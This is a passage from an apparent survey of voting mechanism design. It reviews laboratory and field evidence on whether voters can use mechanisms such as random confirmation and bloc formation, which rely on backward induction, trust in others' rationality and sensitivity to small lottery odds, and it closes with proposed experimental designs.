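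Chopra and colleagues also give a favourable example. In the earlier spending case, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's ideal. The paper studies a modified rule that makes some concessions to the voters just to the left and right of the median. Designers cannot implement this rule in Maskin's sense, but they can implement it safely in mixed equilibrium. The acceptable sets rule out levels below everyone's ideal or above everyone's ideal at profiles with the same median, so a mistake may produce a level that most people dislike, but not an absurd one.

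### Experiments on these lotteries

No published experiment appears to have tested either bloc formation or random confirmation, so any experimental evidence about them is indirect. In 2023 Kirneva and Nuñez wrote that empirical research was still needed to show what the mechanisms would gain over traditional voting. They planned to study them in *participation games*, where members of two rival groups decide whether to vote, and in decisions about public goods. They cited an unpublished manuscript with Dimitrios Xefteris, *Participation games: Design and Experiments*. In May 2026 Nuñez's website listed the published theory article but no experiment on these mechanisms.

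Some of the evidence concerns the problem rather than the remedy. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2016) found in laboratory experiments that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts. Together with Hizen's experiment, this makes it hard to dismiss the quorum equilibrium as purely theoretical. The equilibrium in which everyone votes for *b* has no such support, and Kirneva and Nuñez themselves report a widespread belief that equilibria of this kind are rare in practice.

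### Whether people look ahead

Random confirmation relies on voters to foresee what a panel will do. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) sums up earlier experiments by saying that people are generally bad at such backward induction, especially in longer games, although unusually rational subjects may be very good at it. This favors random confirmation over a roll call, where the first of 101 voters may have to think through a hundred later choices. But under random confirmation a voter must still see that the panel might refuse *b*, and that her vote would then count in the draw. If she misses this, she will think her vote is as useless as it is in an ordinary landslide.

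Voting experiments suggest that voters face difficulties beyond calculation. Friedel Bolle and Philipp Otto, in *Voting behavior under outside pressure* (2022), tested the prediction that voters can defeat a party whip in a roll call but not in a simultaneous vote. Their subjects departed widely from the equilibrium strategy, and sequential votes did not produce significantly more true-majority results than simultaneous ones. Bolle and Otto suspect that people reacted emotionally to the votes cast before theirs. A panel member who has just heard two colleagues refuse may also react emotionally. Such reactions have less room to do harm here because she has only two answers to choose from and one is clearly better for her, but nobody has tested this.

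The field evidence is mixed and comes from professional politicians. The US Senate calls its roll alphabetically, so a senator's place in the voting order does not depend on her view of the bill. Even the more favourable study, by Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby, shows only that experienced politicians anticipate one another's votes, not whether they would respond to a small chance of a lottery.

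### Whether people trust one another to be rational

Of the mechanisms tested in the laboratory, the most similar to random confirmation are multi-stage mechanisms that Moore and Repullo designed for trade between a buyer and a seller. The buyer states what a good is worth, and the seller may challenge the statement. A challenged buyer pays a fine and then receives another offer, which is attractive only if she understated the value. In theory, the buyer tells the truth and the seller doesn't challenge her, so the fine is never charged in equilibrium, just as the lottery should never be held.

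In an experiment by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, subjects lied in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew the value perfectly. Many of the lies came from subjects who doubted that their trading partners would behave rationally, and many of these subjects expected to earn more by lying.

That finding applies less strongly to random confirmation, because the buyers that Aghion and colleagues studied risked a fine, while a voter who doubts the panel only expects a smaller gain. Suppose all the others vote for *b* and voter 1 thinks that each fellow majority voter on the panel has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. Her gain from voting for *a* falls from 2 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. With a bare majority among 101 voters, the same doubt applies to 50 other people and divides an already negligible gain by roughly 200. But the doubt doesn't turn the gain into a loss.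 If *b* is going to win the vote anyway and the panel's answers don't depend on the exact count, a vote for *a* can only improve *a*'s odds in any lottery that follows.

In bloc formation, doubts about other voters disrupt the nominations. A majority voter who suspects that voter 3 will vote carelessly would like to leave voter 3 off her list, but a bare majority has no one to replace voter 3. The equilibrium in which voters 1, 2 and 3 name one another therefore requires each of them to rely on both the votes and the lists of the other two. An ordinary majority vote requires no such trust, because voting truthfully is safe whatever the others do.

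### Whether people respond to small changes in the odds

Both mechanisms depend on voters caring about a lottery in which one more vote shifts the odds slightly. Proportional representation is roughly similar, since each vote shifts the outcome a little. *Information Aggregation and Turnout in Proportional Representation* (Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray, 2019) compared it with majority rule in the laboratory, using subjects who shared a goal but differed in how well informed they were. As theory predicts, poorly informed subjects abstained and left the decision to others, and they did so more often under the proportional rule, where a mistaken vote does more lasting damage. Subjects evidently noticed how the rule turned votes into results and adjusted to it. However, these subjects had no opponents, and the proportional rule always took effect in the elections that used it. A voter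 facing an off-equilibrium lottery has to respond to odds that will take effect only if something goes wrong.

How much voters learn about one another may also matter. In random confirmation, the designer announces the result before calling the panel. Kirneva and Nuñez prove that she can publish only the totals and keep individual ballots secret without changing, in theory, who wins. Voters' actual behaviour may depend more on what they are shown. *Voting War of Attrition* reports experiments on a procedure in which voters can hold out for their option by accepting delay. When voters saw the pattern of support but could not talk, groups chose the efficient option less often and lost more to waiting than under complete secrecy. Letting voters communicate made up for the loss, in ways that depended on who could talk to whom.

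That last result suggests that talking beforehand could help majority voters form a bloc. The hard part is agreeing on names, and voters who can confer can draw up a list. But voters who can do that can also agree to vote for *a* in an ordinary ballot.

An experiment on the mechanisms would therefore need a group in which plain majority voting fails. Subjects may well vote truthfully from the first round. If they did, bloc formation could at best match the ordinary ballot, and mistaken nominations would probably make it do worse. To avoid this, experimenters could let voters abstain, charge them a little for voting, or begin with several rounds in which everyone has reason to vote for *b* and then change some preferences. The last design would show whether a majority voter in a false consensus notices that she can leave it, and whether the others follow.
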